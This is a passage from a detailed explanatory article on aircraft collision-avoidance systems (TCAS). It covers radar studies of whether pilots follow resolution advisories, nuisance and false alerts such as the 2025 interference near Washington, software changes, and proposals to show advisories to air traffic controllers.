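Finally, a pilot may doubt that the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre, as the 747's captain did. The manufacturer considered the 747 capable of following a climb RA at that altitude, so its TCAS did not suppress the advice. Even without spare thrust, the crew could have gained height by giving up speed. The investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its first RA, it would have been at about 37,800 ft at the closest point, roughly 2,000 ft above where the aircraft actually passed.

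The captain's worry had some basis. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission accepted that pulling up too sharply at high altitude could cause buffeting and a stall. But he had probably never practised the manoeuvre at high altitude, since the airline's training guide set its "high altitude" exercises at 5,000 or 11,000 ft. The commission recommended simulator practice in following RAs at high altitude and in handling an RA that conflicts with a controller's instruction. Japan Airlines had already told its crews in May 2001 that they could exchange speed for height.

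## What flight records show about whether pilots follow advisories

Despite ICAO's 2003 rule that pilots must follow a resolution advisory (RA), radar recordings show that many crews do not fly the manoeuvre as TCAS assumes they will. The number depends heavily on how researchers define "following". In one set of European recordings, 34 per cent of crews went the wrong way by one definition and 1 per cent by another.

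When an aircraft has an active RA, its transponder includes the details in its replies to Mode S ground radar. Researchers match these messages with the aircraft's altitude reports to work out how its vertical speed changed. This method captures events that pilots never report. Most of these radars update only every four or five seconds, so the start time of an RA is uncertain by about that much.

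### Boston, 2005 to 2006

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that Lincoln Laboratory monitored traffic within 60 nautical miles of a radar near Boston. On about 190 days between June 2005 and January 2006, the radar recorded 1,725 resolution advisories (RAs), or one every 116 flight hours.

Only 13 per cent of crews responded to climb RAs as TCAS assumes, reacting within five seconds and reaching 1,500 ft per minute. Another 63 per cent responded in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 per cent responded in the wrong direction.

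The 13 per cent figure probably understates how well crews responded. Kuchar and Drumm measured response time up to the point when vertical speed had changed by 400 ft per minute. A pilot who starts after exactly five seconds, accelerating at the standard quarter of g, reaches that point 0.8 seconds later. A radar that updates every five seconds also cannot time such a response precisely. The 24 per cent who manoeuvred in the wrong direction are a greater concern.

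### Large American airports, 2008 to 2016

*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) used a much larger sample of 80,955 encounters recorded by 20 radars around large American airports. It included only encounters that began with a climb or descend RA. It counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 ft per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, which is a lenient test because these RAs call for 1,500 ft per minute.

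By this definition, 56 per cent complied. Those who did usually went on to follow the instruction fairly closely. Their highest vertical speeds averaged about 1,600 ft per minute for climbs and 1,300 for descents.

Almost a third of the encounters took place on approaches to parallel runways. Compliance was 45 per cent there and 62 per cent elsewhere. It fell to 7 per cent when an RA on one of these approaches required the crew to reverse vertical direction, nearly always from descending to climbing. Complying would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the crew could already see.

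### Two ways of judging the same European flights

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not judge whether pilots followed 144 "Monitor vertical speed" RAs, because the radar message does not include the vertical speeds the pilot has to avoid.

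They judged the rest in two ways. Method A strictly applies guidance that EUROCONTROL wrote with IATA, the airlines' trade association. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA requires. Method B also considers how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the RA began. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of g to change the vertical speed, with a tolerance of 300 ft per minute for errors in the data.

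Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 ft per minute when TCAS announces "Level off, level off". The pilot reacts after five seconds and reduces the climb exactly as TCAS assumes. Three seconds later the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 ft per minute. Method A counts this as an opposite response because the aircraft is still going up, while Method B counts it as following the RA.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A (1,032 RAs) | Method B (894 RAs) |
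|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No measurable response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The Method B total leaves out 135 level-off RAs, but the study's breakdown by operator type includes them and gives almost the same shares.

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, repeated the 34 per cent figure as the share of crews who manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the RA. This is misleading because most of these aircraft were still slowing a climb or descent that had begun before the RA. Michalski and Drozdowski suspected that Method A counted too many opposite responses, but wanted onboard data to confirm it. Method B is a better measure of pilots' responses because it tests for a change after the RA.

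Even Method B shows poor compliance with the RAs that demand the most from the crew. Only 30 per cent of crews followed a climb RA and 34 per cent a descend RA, and in both cases almost a quarter made no measurable response. About two-thirds followed a level-off RA. Across all types of RA, 59 per cent of airline crews complied, compared with 40 per cent of business jet crews.

Failing to respond to an RA could matter a great deal when aircraft were close. In encounters with a climb or descend RA where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile and 1,000 ft of each other, vertical separation averaged about 460 ft for the seven crews who followed the RA and about 280 ft for the 26 who did not respond. One of those 26 had only 24 ft. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

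### Why the published shares differ

According to the *TCAS RA Survey* page on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, earlier estimates of how often pilots did not follow RAs ranged from 1 to 35 per cent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency funded a project, *COCAM*, to compare and harmonise national monitoring programmes because it considered the differences between them important.

Much of the variation comes from how each study defines compliance. A crew that reaches 600 ft per minute after 12 seconds complies by Londner and Moss's test but not by the Boston one. The results are much closer when the test is only whether the aircraft responded in the right direction. By that measure, compliance was 76 per cent for climb RAs around Boston and 73 per cent for climb and descend RAs in Europe, using Method B. The nearest American equivalent is Londner and Moss's 62 per cent for RAs away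 from parallel approaches, though their test also required the aircraft to reach 400 ft per minute.

The mix of encounters also affects measured compliance. Level-off RAs, which crews follow more often, made up 65 per cent of the European sample, while Londner and Moss excluded them. The European recordings contained only about one RA per 7,000 flight hours, compared with one per 116 around Boston. Kuchar and Drumm attributed the high American rate partly to controllers letting pilots keep their own distance from traffic they could see. An American sample therefore contains more RAs that crews had reason to consider unnecessary.

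The European study is still the main source of recent rates, but its first edition came out in October 2020, so the recordings are more than six years old. Airlines' onboard recorders hold better data, but airlines seldom release it for commercial and legal reasons. IATA recommends that airlines use Method B to check their own crews, and it planned to add the method's measures to a shared dashboard for participating airlines in 2025. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) reports that RAs have been more frequent in Switzerland since 2022, but a count of RAs does not show how crews responded.

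### Why crews do not follow

Radar records what an aircraft did, but not what its pilots saw, heard or intended. A crew that ignored an RA because the other aircraft was clearly in sight can leave the same trace as a crew that misunderstood the instruction. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews responded as they did, but the pattern of responses fits some explanations better than others.

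Many of the opposite responses probably occurred because pilots could see the other aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm believed this explained some of those around Boston, and FAA guidance made an exception for pilots who had the other aircraft in sight. Londner and Moss found lower compliance when the aircraft were closer together, which tends to happen at lower speeds and altitudes, where pilots are more likely to see each other.

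Michalski and Drozdowski's figures partly support this explanation, although they thought their data contradicted it because crews also failed to follow RAs at high altitude. Method A classed 30 per cent of responses to climb RAs below 10,000 ft as opposite, compared with 9 per cent above. But weak responses were more common at high altitude, where sighting the traffic is a less likely reason.

In the European data, 41 crews had made no measurable response to a climb or descend RA after eight seconds and still had the same kind of RA four seconds later. Only one of them had started to move in the right direction by then, so most were not just a few seconds slow. They may have decided not to respond, or they may not have noticed or understood the RA. Surprise should mainly make crews respond late, so it is a less plausible explanation for these cases than for the many weak responses.

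Some manoeuvres also seem harder to accept than others. Among European crews who received a climb RA, 40 per cent followed it if they were already climbing and 25 per cent if they were descending. Michalski and Drozdowski reported that descending crews followed descend RAs more often than climbing crews did, but their table shows 37 per cent of descending crews following and 43 per cent of climbing ones. Crews in level flight responded least. Of the 38 who received a climb or descend RA, 24 made no measurable change. Both crews over Überlingen were in level flight shortly before their RAs, so this result deserves a larger study.

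A controller's clearance can influence a crew even when nobody speaks during the RA. Most level-off RAs occur when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned level and another aircraft is at the next level. Many people in aviation believe that pilots often wait until they reach the assigned level before levelling off, and the European recordings are consistent with this. In one example, the crew followed the clearance instead of the RA, responding more than 20 seconds after the RA. The aircraft still passed 952 ft apart because the other aircraft also stayed where the controller expected it.

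These studies cannot establish how often a controller gives a contradictory instruction during an RA. Londner and Moss had no record of controllers' instructions, and the European analysis used only radar data.

Needless alerts may also make pilots less willing to follow advisories, as Kuchar and Drumm warned. In one American analysis that Londner and Moss cite, about half of all RAs came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 ft. But researchers cannot tell from radar data whether pilots ignored an RA because they distrusted it or because they had a good view of the traffic, since both are likely in busy airspace near airports.

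EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots and received 3,800 replies from 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017. A significant number admitted that crews often do not follow RAs. Because the survey was voluntary, it cannot give a reliable rate of non-compliance, but it supports the radar evidence that the problem is real. Airbus cites the poor compliance in EUROCONTROL's study as a reason to give crews more automatic help in flying RAs.

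### When both aircraft go the same way

Kuchar and Drumm describe an encounter near Boston in April 2005 between an aircraft with TCAS and one without. The first crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. The second aircraft began to descend at about the same time, presumably because its pilot had seen the first and was trying to avoid it. TCAS then issued an advisory to descend faster, and the second aircraft also descended faster.

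TCAS kept advising a descent even after the second aircraft had dropped below the first. It reversed the resolution advisory only as they passed, within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Kuchar and Drumm mention no controller's instruction in this case. The encounter shows that a pilot's own attempt to avoid a collision can create the same problem as the controller's instruction to the Tupolev over Überlingen.

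The Boston programme found two cases in which TCAS did not reverse an RA in time. In Europe, researchers identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its RA, TCAS did not reverse, and a collision or near miss followed. EUROCONTROL estimated that this situation arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years.

The estimate of one collision every four years was probably too high. Europe had no further collision of this kind between Überlingen and the end of 2015, when the corrected software became mandatory there. At the estimated rate, the chance of such a long gap would have been less than 5 per cent. Crews may also have flown against their RAs less often after the 2003 rule change. But the near misses still showed that the software failure at Überlingen was not unique.

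### Version 7.1

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) describes two safety problems that the new version was meant to correct: the reversal logic and an instruction that some crews flew the wrong way.

The spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft per minute, but it did not include a direction, and the pilot had to read the target rate from the display. A pilot who misread it could climb or descend faster and move towards the other aircraft. These instructions made up nearly two-thirds of resolution advisories in European airspace, according to *Separation Anxiety* (2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World*, so even a small proportion of mistakes could matter.

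Trainers had tried to solve the problem by reminding pilots what the old instruction meant. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off" and a single target vertical speed of zero. Pilots no longer have to work out which way to adjust, although levelling off sometimes requires a larger change than the old instruction did.

The change to the reversal logic corrected the mistaken assumption that crews would obey their RAs. Of the two aircraft over Überlingen, the Tupolev had the lower Mode S address, so only its TCAS could start a reversal. That TCAS assumed the crew were about to obey the climb RA, so until the last few seconds it predicted that the aircraft would pass safely. Kuchar and Drumm point out that giving the Boeing the lower address would probably not have helped, because the 100 ft condition would still have blocked a reversal.

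Version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft is moving as the RA requires. If it isn't, TCAS predicts the outcome from the aircraft's real vertical speed. Version 7.1 also drops the 100 ft condition when both aircraft are moving the same way. With these two changes, TCAS would have reversed the RAs over Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower address.

The software appeared in 2010, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The European Union required it on new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and on existing ones from 1 December 2015. ICAO required it for new installations from 1 January 2014 and on all aircraft covered by its standard from 1 January 2017. Older software remained common in the United States for years. About 37 per cent of the recordings in the American monitoring system that Londner and Moss used came from aircraft with version 6.04a, which is older than the version on the aircraft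 over Überlingen.

European monitoring since then suggests that the new wording works. Using Method B, Michalski and Drozdowski found only one opposite response among 759 level-off RAs. Very few crews now seem to misunderstand which way to go, although about three in ten respond too weakly. The size of the improvement is unknown because nobody had measured responses to the old instruction in the same way.

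There is much less evidence on reversals. In the year of European data, only five second RAs that lasted long enough to assess were reversals. After eight seconds, three of the crews had reached or exceeded the required vertical speed, one had responded too weakly, and one was still moving the wrong way. These results come from Method A, so the crew moving the wrong way may not have had time to change direction. Five cases are too few to tell how crews usually respond.

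## Needless advisories and new conflicts caused by following them

Pilots who follow every RA will also follow unnecessary ones. In EUROCONTROL's radar recordings, most aircraft were still more than 800 ft apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally when the RA began. Following an unnecessary RA can take an aircraft off the path its controller expects, sometimes towards other traffic.

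### False, nuisance and seemingly needless advisories

A false advisory occurs when a fault or a bad track makes TCAS respond to an aircraft that does not exist or is not where TCAS places it. A nuisance advisory is one that TCAS issues as designed, but for a real aircraft that would have stayed safely away. Under ICAO's test, which EUROCONTROL sets out in its guide, an RA counts as a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the two aircraft would have been less than 750 ft apart vertically and, at the same moment, less than 2 nautical miles apart horizontally (1.2 below FL 100).

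Some RAs look needless only because they worked. If two aircraft would have passed 200 ft apart but a crew's climb increases that to 900 ft, the encounter may seem harmless from the cockpit. ICAO judges whether an RA was needed by what would have happened without it. Analysts can work that out later from recorded tracks, but a pilot can't in the five seconds available to respond.

Transponder faults, ground tests and formation flying can all cause false advisories. If a fault lets an aircraft's transponder answer its own TCAS, TCAS may track a false target at the aircraft's own position and altitude and issue an RA against it without a prior TA. A technician who tests a transponder on the ground with a simulated altitude can create a false target in front of an aircraft flying overhead. Two fighters in formation with older transponders may reply at almost the same moment, and TCAS may then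 misread their altitude. The crew cannot recognise any of these cases in flight, so they have to follow the RA.

### The false alerts near Washington in March 2025

In the first week of March 2025, about a month after the midair collision near Reagan National Airport, TCAS units on airliners and Coast Guard aircraft in the same area issued ten false RAs. Crews also made three go-arounds, abandoning the landing and climbing away. These figures come from a letter by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), who got them from an FAA briefing.

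According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands. It concluded that the Secret Service had operated outside those limits and had not told the FAA it was switching the equipment on.

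Senator Ted Cruz gave a similar account at a hearing that month. He said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology on 1 March, and that the Navy had used the same band as TCAS although the FAA had warned both against using that band. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. Cruz called it "deeply disturbing" that government agencies had set off urgent cockpit alerts so soon after the collision, according to Fortune (2025).

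FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied carrying out any such testing on 1 March. The denial does not necessarily contradict the FAA's finding, since the equipment could have been in use against a suspected drone. Counter-drone equipment is the best-supported explanation for the alerts because the FAA based it on measurements, but in April the two House members were still asking whether it had been switched on for testing or to counter a drone.

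Researchers have shown in the laboratory that deliberately transmitted false signals can produce TCAS alerts, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a security advisory about this in January 2025.

### Levelling off 1,000 ft from another aircraft

The most common nuisance advisory in Europe can occur without any fault or interference. Suppose a jet is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards its cleared level of FL 350 while another cruises at FL 360. TCAS has no data on the clearance, so the climbing jet meets the 35-second altitude test when it is 1,750 ft below the other aircraft. If it is still climbing at the full rate then, 750 ft short of its own level, and the two are also close enough horizontally, the crew hears "Level off, level off", although they were already about to do so.

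The cruising jet usually receives no RA, because TCAS applies a shorter time limit to the altitude test when its own aircraft is level, 25 seconds at this height. To meet that limit, the climbing jet would have to come within 1,250 ft while still climbing at its full rate, and by then it has normally begun to level off. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 RAs around five large American urban areas in 2008 and 2009. In 97 per cent of the encounters where two TCAS-equipped aircraft ended up 1,000 ft apart after a level-off, only the aircraft that was levelling off received an RA.

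If TCAS waited to see whether the climb stopped, a slow response from the crew could leave too little separation. A jet that flew through FL 350 by mistake would be only 20 seconds from the other aircraft's altitude. A crew that reacted after five seconds and levelled off at a quarter of g would stop about 600 ft below the other aircraft, which is just the separation TCAS is designed to provide at this altitude. SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, likewise notes that only a few seconds remain when an aircraft overshoots its level at high vertical speed.

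When one aircraft climbs and another descends to level off 1,000 ft apart, their vertical speeds add up. *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* (Botargues, 2012) gives the example of an A320 climbing to FL 130 at 2,800 ft per minute while an A340 descends to FL 140 at 2,200 ft per minute. Both crews are following their clearances correctly, but they receive RAs at FL 123 and FL 147, when the aircraft are 2,400 ft apart vertically and closing at 5,000 ft per minute. At that rate they would reach the same altitude in about 29 seconds, just under the 30-second alert threshold for that altitude.

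A needless resolution advisory (RA) can become dangerous if the crew misunderstands it. Learmount describes an A319 that was climbing to FL 260 while a Fokker 100 descended to FL 270. The A319's crew received the old instruction to adjust vertical speed, which required them to climb more slowly, but they climbed faster and went through their cleared level. The Fokker's crew correctly followed a climb RA, and the two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 1.3 nautical miles apart. If both had levelled off as cleared, they would have been separated vertically by 1,000 ft. The "Level off" wording in version 7.1 makes this mistake much less likely.

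### Traffic 500 ft away

In the United States, controllers may keep an airliner only 500 ft vertically from an aircraft flying under visual rules. TCAS issues an RA when two aircraft are close enough horizontally and within 600 ft vertically (more at high altitude), so this legal spacing can produce an RA even when both aircraft are level. Olszta and Olson linked 66 per cent of the RAs they studied to this spacing, and only 7 per cent to aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart.

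The reverse is true in Europe, where about two-thirds of RAs are level-off advisories. Much of the difference probably comes from the airspace studied. The American data came from busy areas around airports, while most of the European encounters took place above FL 290. Above 18,000 ft, where American rules do not permit visual flight, Olszta and Olson found that 71 per cent of RAs came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart and none from 500 ft spacing.

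Whether the 500 ft cases are nuisances depends on the definition. Olszta and Olson cite a broad ICAO description that calls an RA unnecessary if there was no risk of collision. By that standard, about three-quarters of their RAs may have been unnecessary. But two aircraft passing 500 ft apart vertically and half a mile apart horizontally do not meet ICAO's numerical test for a nuisance, because both distances are below its limits. Olszta and Olson also sorted encounters by how far apart the aircraft actually passed, so their figures may include some that would have been closer without the RA.

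The designers chose to issue RAs in these cases because two aircraft 500 ft apart vertically would reach the same altitude in about 20 seconds if one started to climb or descend towards the other at 1,500 ft per minute. When both aircraft were level, 90 per cent of these RAs were "Monitor vertical speed", which requires the crew only to maintain their current vertical speed. A needless alert like this takes some of the crew's attention but does not change the aircraft's flight path.

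About 15 per cent of the RAs linked to 500 ft or 1,000 ft spacing told the crew to climb or descend. Some of these were justified because one aircraft was manoeuvring towards the other. Olszta and Olson suspected that others came from poor altitude data, since most of the other aircraft reported altitude only in steps of 100 ft.

### Parallel approaches

Two aircraft approaching parallel runways may fly about a mile apart for several minutes. Their range hardly changes, so tau should be very long and TCAS should issue no advisory. A long tau can be misleading, though, because if one aircraft suddenly turns towards the other, tau triggers no warning until there is little time left to react.

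Once two aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles and likely to pass close to each other, TCAS does not let tau, their range divided by their closing speed, rise again. Suppose one aircraft is turning to line up with its runway, 1.5 nautical miles from its neighbour and closing at 300 knots, which gives a tau of 18 seconds. When it straightens out at a range of one nautical mile, the closing speed falls to 30 knots, and tau would normally jump to two minutes. TCAS keeps tau at 18 seconds, which is below the 20-second threshold for a resolution advisory (RA) between 2,350 and 5,000 ft, and issues an RA as soon as the aircraft also meet the altitude test.

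EUROCONTROL has received reports of such RAs from several European airports, typically when the aircraft were about 600 ft apart vertically and a mile apart horizontally. Some led to a missed approach. Very few parallel approaches in Europe trigger these RAs, but Olszta and Olson report that approaches to closely spaced runways accounted for about 16 per cent of RAs in the controlled airspace around the busiest American airports.

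Pilots can prevent these RAs by switching TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, where the authorities allow it. But this also removes RAs against every other aircraft, including one that strays into the approach path. Other TCAS units treat the aircraft as if it had no TCAS II, so they cannot coordinate with it. ICAO recommends leaving RAs switched on, which seems right because an unnecessary go-around is much less serious than a collision.

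### How often crews receive advisories

European radar recordings contain about three and a half RAs a day. According to figures that airlines gave EUROCONTROL, short- and medium-haul aircraft received one RA in about 3,000 flights and long-haul aircraft one in about 1,050. TAs were far more common, at one in 14 short- and medium-haul flights and one in 11 long-haul flights. A short-haul pilot who makes 500 flights a year would therefore receive an RA about once every six years, and it may well be needless.

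### Slowing down before the cleared level

The simplest remedy for level-off RAs is to climb or descend more slowly before levelling off. ICAO recommends no more than 1,500 ft per minute in the last 1,000 ft when the crew knows of another aircraft at or approaching the next level. At that rate, an aircraft would have to come within 875 ft of the other to meet the 35-second test, but it levels off 1,000 ft away.

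The recommendation works less well when both aircraft are moving vertically. Two aircraft that each slow to 1,500 ft per minute still close at a combined 3,000 ft per minute, so they can meet the test when 1,750 ft apart. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that some RAs will occur even if crews follow the recommendation.

More than half of the European level-off RAs came at vertical speeds above 2,000 ft per minute, and another third between 1,501 and 2,000. These shares are uncertain, because EUROCONTROL also reports that only 17 per cent of all aircraft with RAs exceeded 2,000 ft per minute, about half what the level-off cases alone would imply. Either way, many crews were climbing or descending too fast for the remedy to work. Botargues reports that several airlines had omitted the limits from their procedures, and that some pilots admitted not always applying them.

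Reducing vertical speed from 3,000 to 1,500 ft per minute also increases the time needed for the last 1,000 ft from 20 to 40 seconds. Controllers sometimes need an aircraft to climb or descend quickly, and an instruction to do so overrides the recommendation. Drozdowski, in *ACAS Bulletin 22*, describes a controller who told an Embraer at FL 350 to be level at FL 330 within two minutes. The Embraer had to pass through FL 340, where there were two Boeing 737s, and its crew did not follow the vertical speed instruction. A pilot who reduces vertical speed to avoid an RA could disrupt separation in the same way.

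### Airbus's altitude-capture function

After a crew responded wrongly to an RA during a level-off in March 2003, French accident investigators asked manufacturers to consider changing how autopilots level off. Airbus developed TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), which slows the aircraft automatically, but only when a TA has confirmed traffic nearby.

In the example of the jet climbing to FL 350 at 3,000 ft per minute, the TA comes when the two aircraft are about 2,400 ft apart vertically. TCAP then reduces the climb rate with an acceleration of 0.15 g, three times the usual rate for levelling off. About five seconds later, the jet is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute and the aircraft are still about 2,200 ft apart, so the RA never comes. TCAP works through the autopilot or through the guidance bars that a pilot follows by hand.

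Botargues reports a SESAR assessment of TCAP using a large set of simulated encounters representing European traffic. TCAP prevented more than 95 per cent of the RAs that occur when aircraft level off 1,000 ft apart. Such RAs made up more than 55 per cent of the total, so an aircraft with TCAP should receive about half as many RAs overall. Both aircraft in an encounter benefit even if only one has TCAP.

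TCAP adds an average of 40 seconds to the time taken to reach the level, but only on flights where a TA occurs during the level-off. If a controller has asked for a particular vertical speed, the crew may have to intervene to keep TCAP from reducing it. These drawbacks are still smaller than those of asking every crew to slow down before every level-off. TCAP also does not weaken TCAS, because an aircraft that fails to level off can still receive an RA. However, the estimated benefit comes from simulation, not from a count of RAs before and after airlines installed TCAP.

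The function is standard on the A350, on A330s built since October 2017 and on A320-family aircraft built since early 2021, according to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. Airlines can add it to many older aircraft. EUROCONTROL noted in April 2025 that it was not yet available with ACAS Xa.

### Changing the thresholds

Engineers can also change the conditions under which TCAS issues an RA, as they had to when Europe reduced the spacing between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 ft to 1,000 ft in 2002. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* advised operators to replace version 6.04a with version 7.0 as soon as possible, because the older software gave more nuisance advisories at the new spacing.

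Shorter warnings would prevent more needless RAs but leave less time to escape in a real emergency. Cutting the warning from 35 to 25 seconds would reduce the height gained in a standard climb from about 710 ft to 460 ft. SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* therefore combines a shorter threshold with a faster response to the RA. This makes sense only if the aircraft does respond faster, and radar studies suggest that many pilots would not.

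ACAS Xa weighs the estimated risk of a collision against the drawbacks of an alert instead of relying on a single time threshold. ICAO expects it to produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Xa also has no rule that keeps tau low on parallel approaches, and its Xo addition can prevent unwanted RAs when the runways are at least 3,000 ft apart.

But Xa, unlike TCAS II, can issue RAs against aircraft climbing or descending at 10,000 ft per minute or more, so EUROCONTROL expects more RAs against military jets where they fly close to civil traffic. All of these effects are forecasts, not results from airline service.

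### Overshooting and injuries

An RA normally moves an aircraft a few hundred feet. In the European recordings, the average RA lasted 25 seconds, in which time a standard climb gains about 460 ft. Few European crews overreacted to their RAs, but a crew that climbs at 3,000 ft per minute gains about 840 ft in the same time, most of the way to the next flight level.

A correct response is also gentle. Starting a descent at a quarter of g makes everyone on board feel about three-quarters of their normal weight. This may unsteady someone who is standing but will not lift them off the floor, which takes a downward acceleration of more than 1 g. The injuries off Yaizu are evidence of the danger of a late escape manoeuvre, not of following an RA. A crew that overreacted to an RA could hurt people in the same way, but radar recordings do not show injuries, so they cannot be used to measure how often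 this happens.

### When a third aircraft is involved

An aircraft that leaves its level to avoid one threat may come into conflict with a third aircraft. If the third aircraft then receives its own RA and moves towards a fourth, EUROCONTROL calls this a domino effect. This is most likely in a holding pattern, where aircraft waiting to land circle over the same point at levels 1,000 ft apart. Elsewhere, a third aircraft is less likely to be close enough horizontally at that moment.

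EUROCONTROL describes such encounters as rare but gives no rate. It mentions holding patterns as a likely setting but describes no particular incident. The risk of a secondary conflict is therefore real but poorly measured. In simulated encounters, researchers separately count the collisions that TCAS causes, which they call "induced" collisions.

TCAS tracks at least 30 aircraft at once and checks each one every second, so it can change the RA if a third aircraft becomes a threat. If both threats are below, a climb avoids both.

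If one threat is above and the other below, TCAS can combine a limit on climbing with a limit on descending. Suppose a jet at FL 360 would pass 500 ft below one aircraft and 500 ft above another. Climbing or descending 100 ft would give it the 600 ft that TCAS seeks from one of them but only 400 ft from the other, so staying level is probably the best option available.

EUROCONTROL argues that avoiding an imminent collision outweighs the possibility of a later conflict. This is reasonable when the first threat is real, because a collision half a minute away is more urgent than a conflict with a third aircraft that may not be nearby. The argument is less persuasive for a nuisance RA, because there was no initial danger to justify risking a new conflict, but the crew cannot tell in time whether an RA is a nuisance.

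The controller may be able to help by moving the third aircraft if its crew has not reported an RA, but only after learning that the first aircraft is leaving its level.

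## Whether controllers should see cockpit advisories on their screens

A controller usually learns that an aircraft is leaving its level to follow an RA when the crew reports it by radio. Until then, the controller has to keep separating the aircraft and may order the opposite of what TCAS advises. RA downlink, a proposed remedy, automatically sends the advisory to the controller's screen. The BFU recommended developing it after the Überlingen collision, where the controller never heard the Boeing crew's report. Some control centres now use it, and others have refused it or switched it off.

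### How late the reports come

Pilots learn to fly the aircraft first, navigate second and communicate third, so a late report often means the crew is doing its job. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites 2009 studies in which pilots reported only 48 per cent of climb and descend RAs. According to the same source, pilots reported half of all RAs within 16 seconds, which presumably means half of those they reported at all.

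The average delay is longer. According to EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), which used a mathematical model by the British company QinetiQ, an en-route controller becomes aware of an RA about 30 seconds after the pilot receives it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 16-second figure, because a few very late reports can raise an average a lot.

At high altitude, an RA comes about 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest to each other. If the crew climbs as TCAS assumes, 30 seconds after the RA their aircraft has gained almost 600 ft and is about five seconds from the closest point. Below 10,000 ft, where the warning is 25 seconds or less, the two aircraft would already have passed each other by then.

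Pilots' reports of resolution advisories (RAs) can also be hard to use. SKYbrary describes some as long, incomplete or wrong, so the controller has to ask again. Licu (2015), then head of a safety unit at EUROCONTROL, adds in *Why Display TCAS Resolution Advisories at Controller Working Positions* that crews often give the wrong call sign or leave it out. Licu also points out that RAs are rare and stressful and come when the workload is already high.

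On 17 June 2006, a controller near Zurich cleared a Boeing 737 to descend to the level of a Fokker 100 whose path it was about to cross. *Schlussbericht Nr. 1982*, the final report of the Swiss Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen, found that both crews followed their resolution advisories (RAs) at once and reported them promptly in the correct words. The aircraft passed 1,500 ft apart vertically. But the 737's report came only 14 seconds before the paths crossed, and the Fokker's crew mentioned their RA when the controller called them about the traffic. The crews were also on different frequencies, so each report went to a different controller.

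### Getting the advisory to the ground

The Mode S radar replies that researchers use to study pilots' responses could also be used to show resolution advisories on controllers' screens. According to a working paper for ICAO's Eleventh Air Navigation Conference, controllers did not see these advisories because few centres had Mode S radar, and their computers did not decode or display the message.

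EUROCONTROL's *Technical Study of RA Downlink Methods* compared in detail four ways for ground stations to receive RAs: radar replies, a separate broadcast of the RA, the coordination messages between two TCAS units, and extended squitter, the kind of transmission that also carries ADS-B. Radar replies were the best option wherever Mode S radar was available, and extended squitter was a possible alternative elsewhere. A network of receivers built only for RAs would not have been worth the cost.

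Unlike a broadcast, a radar reply has to wait until the rotating antenna next points at the aircraft. QinetiQ's model added up this wait, the transmission time and the time the controller needs to notice and understand the message. With radar replies, the controller would know about the RA within nine seconds in 95 per cent of cases. After nine seconds, a crew that responds in the standard way has climbed only about 60 ft and, at high altitude, has 26 seconds left. EUROCONTROL's summary of the study gives no matching figure for extended squitter.

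Even an instant display of RAs could not stop an instruction the controller had already given, and both over Überlingen and off Yaizu the controller had given one before the RAs began. A display is more likely to prevent a later instruction, such as the one the Zurich controller repeated to the Tupolev seven seconds after the RA. But his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so a display that relied on it might have come too late to prevent that instruction too.

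### The trials with controllers

EUROCONTROL started the FARADS project in 2003. *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) describes the project's first experiment, in which 30 controllers from ten European centres watched recorded traffic much as an instructor watches a trainee. They saw the traffic either without resolution advisories (RAs) or with one of three displays that showed RAs in different levels of detail. The scenarios included mistakes by pilots and controllers, false alerts, and aircraft climbing or descending fast.

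When resolution advisories (RAs) appeared on their screens, the controllers remembered better which ones TCAS had issued, but they did not understand the conflict any better or predict more accurately what would happen next. Most of them still expected the display to reduce instructions that contradict RAs. The experiment could not test this because the controllers could only watch, not give instructions.

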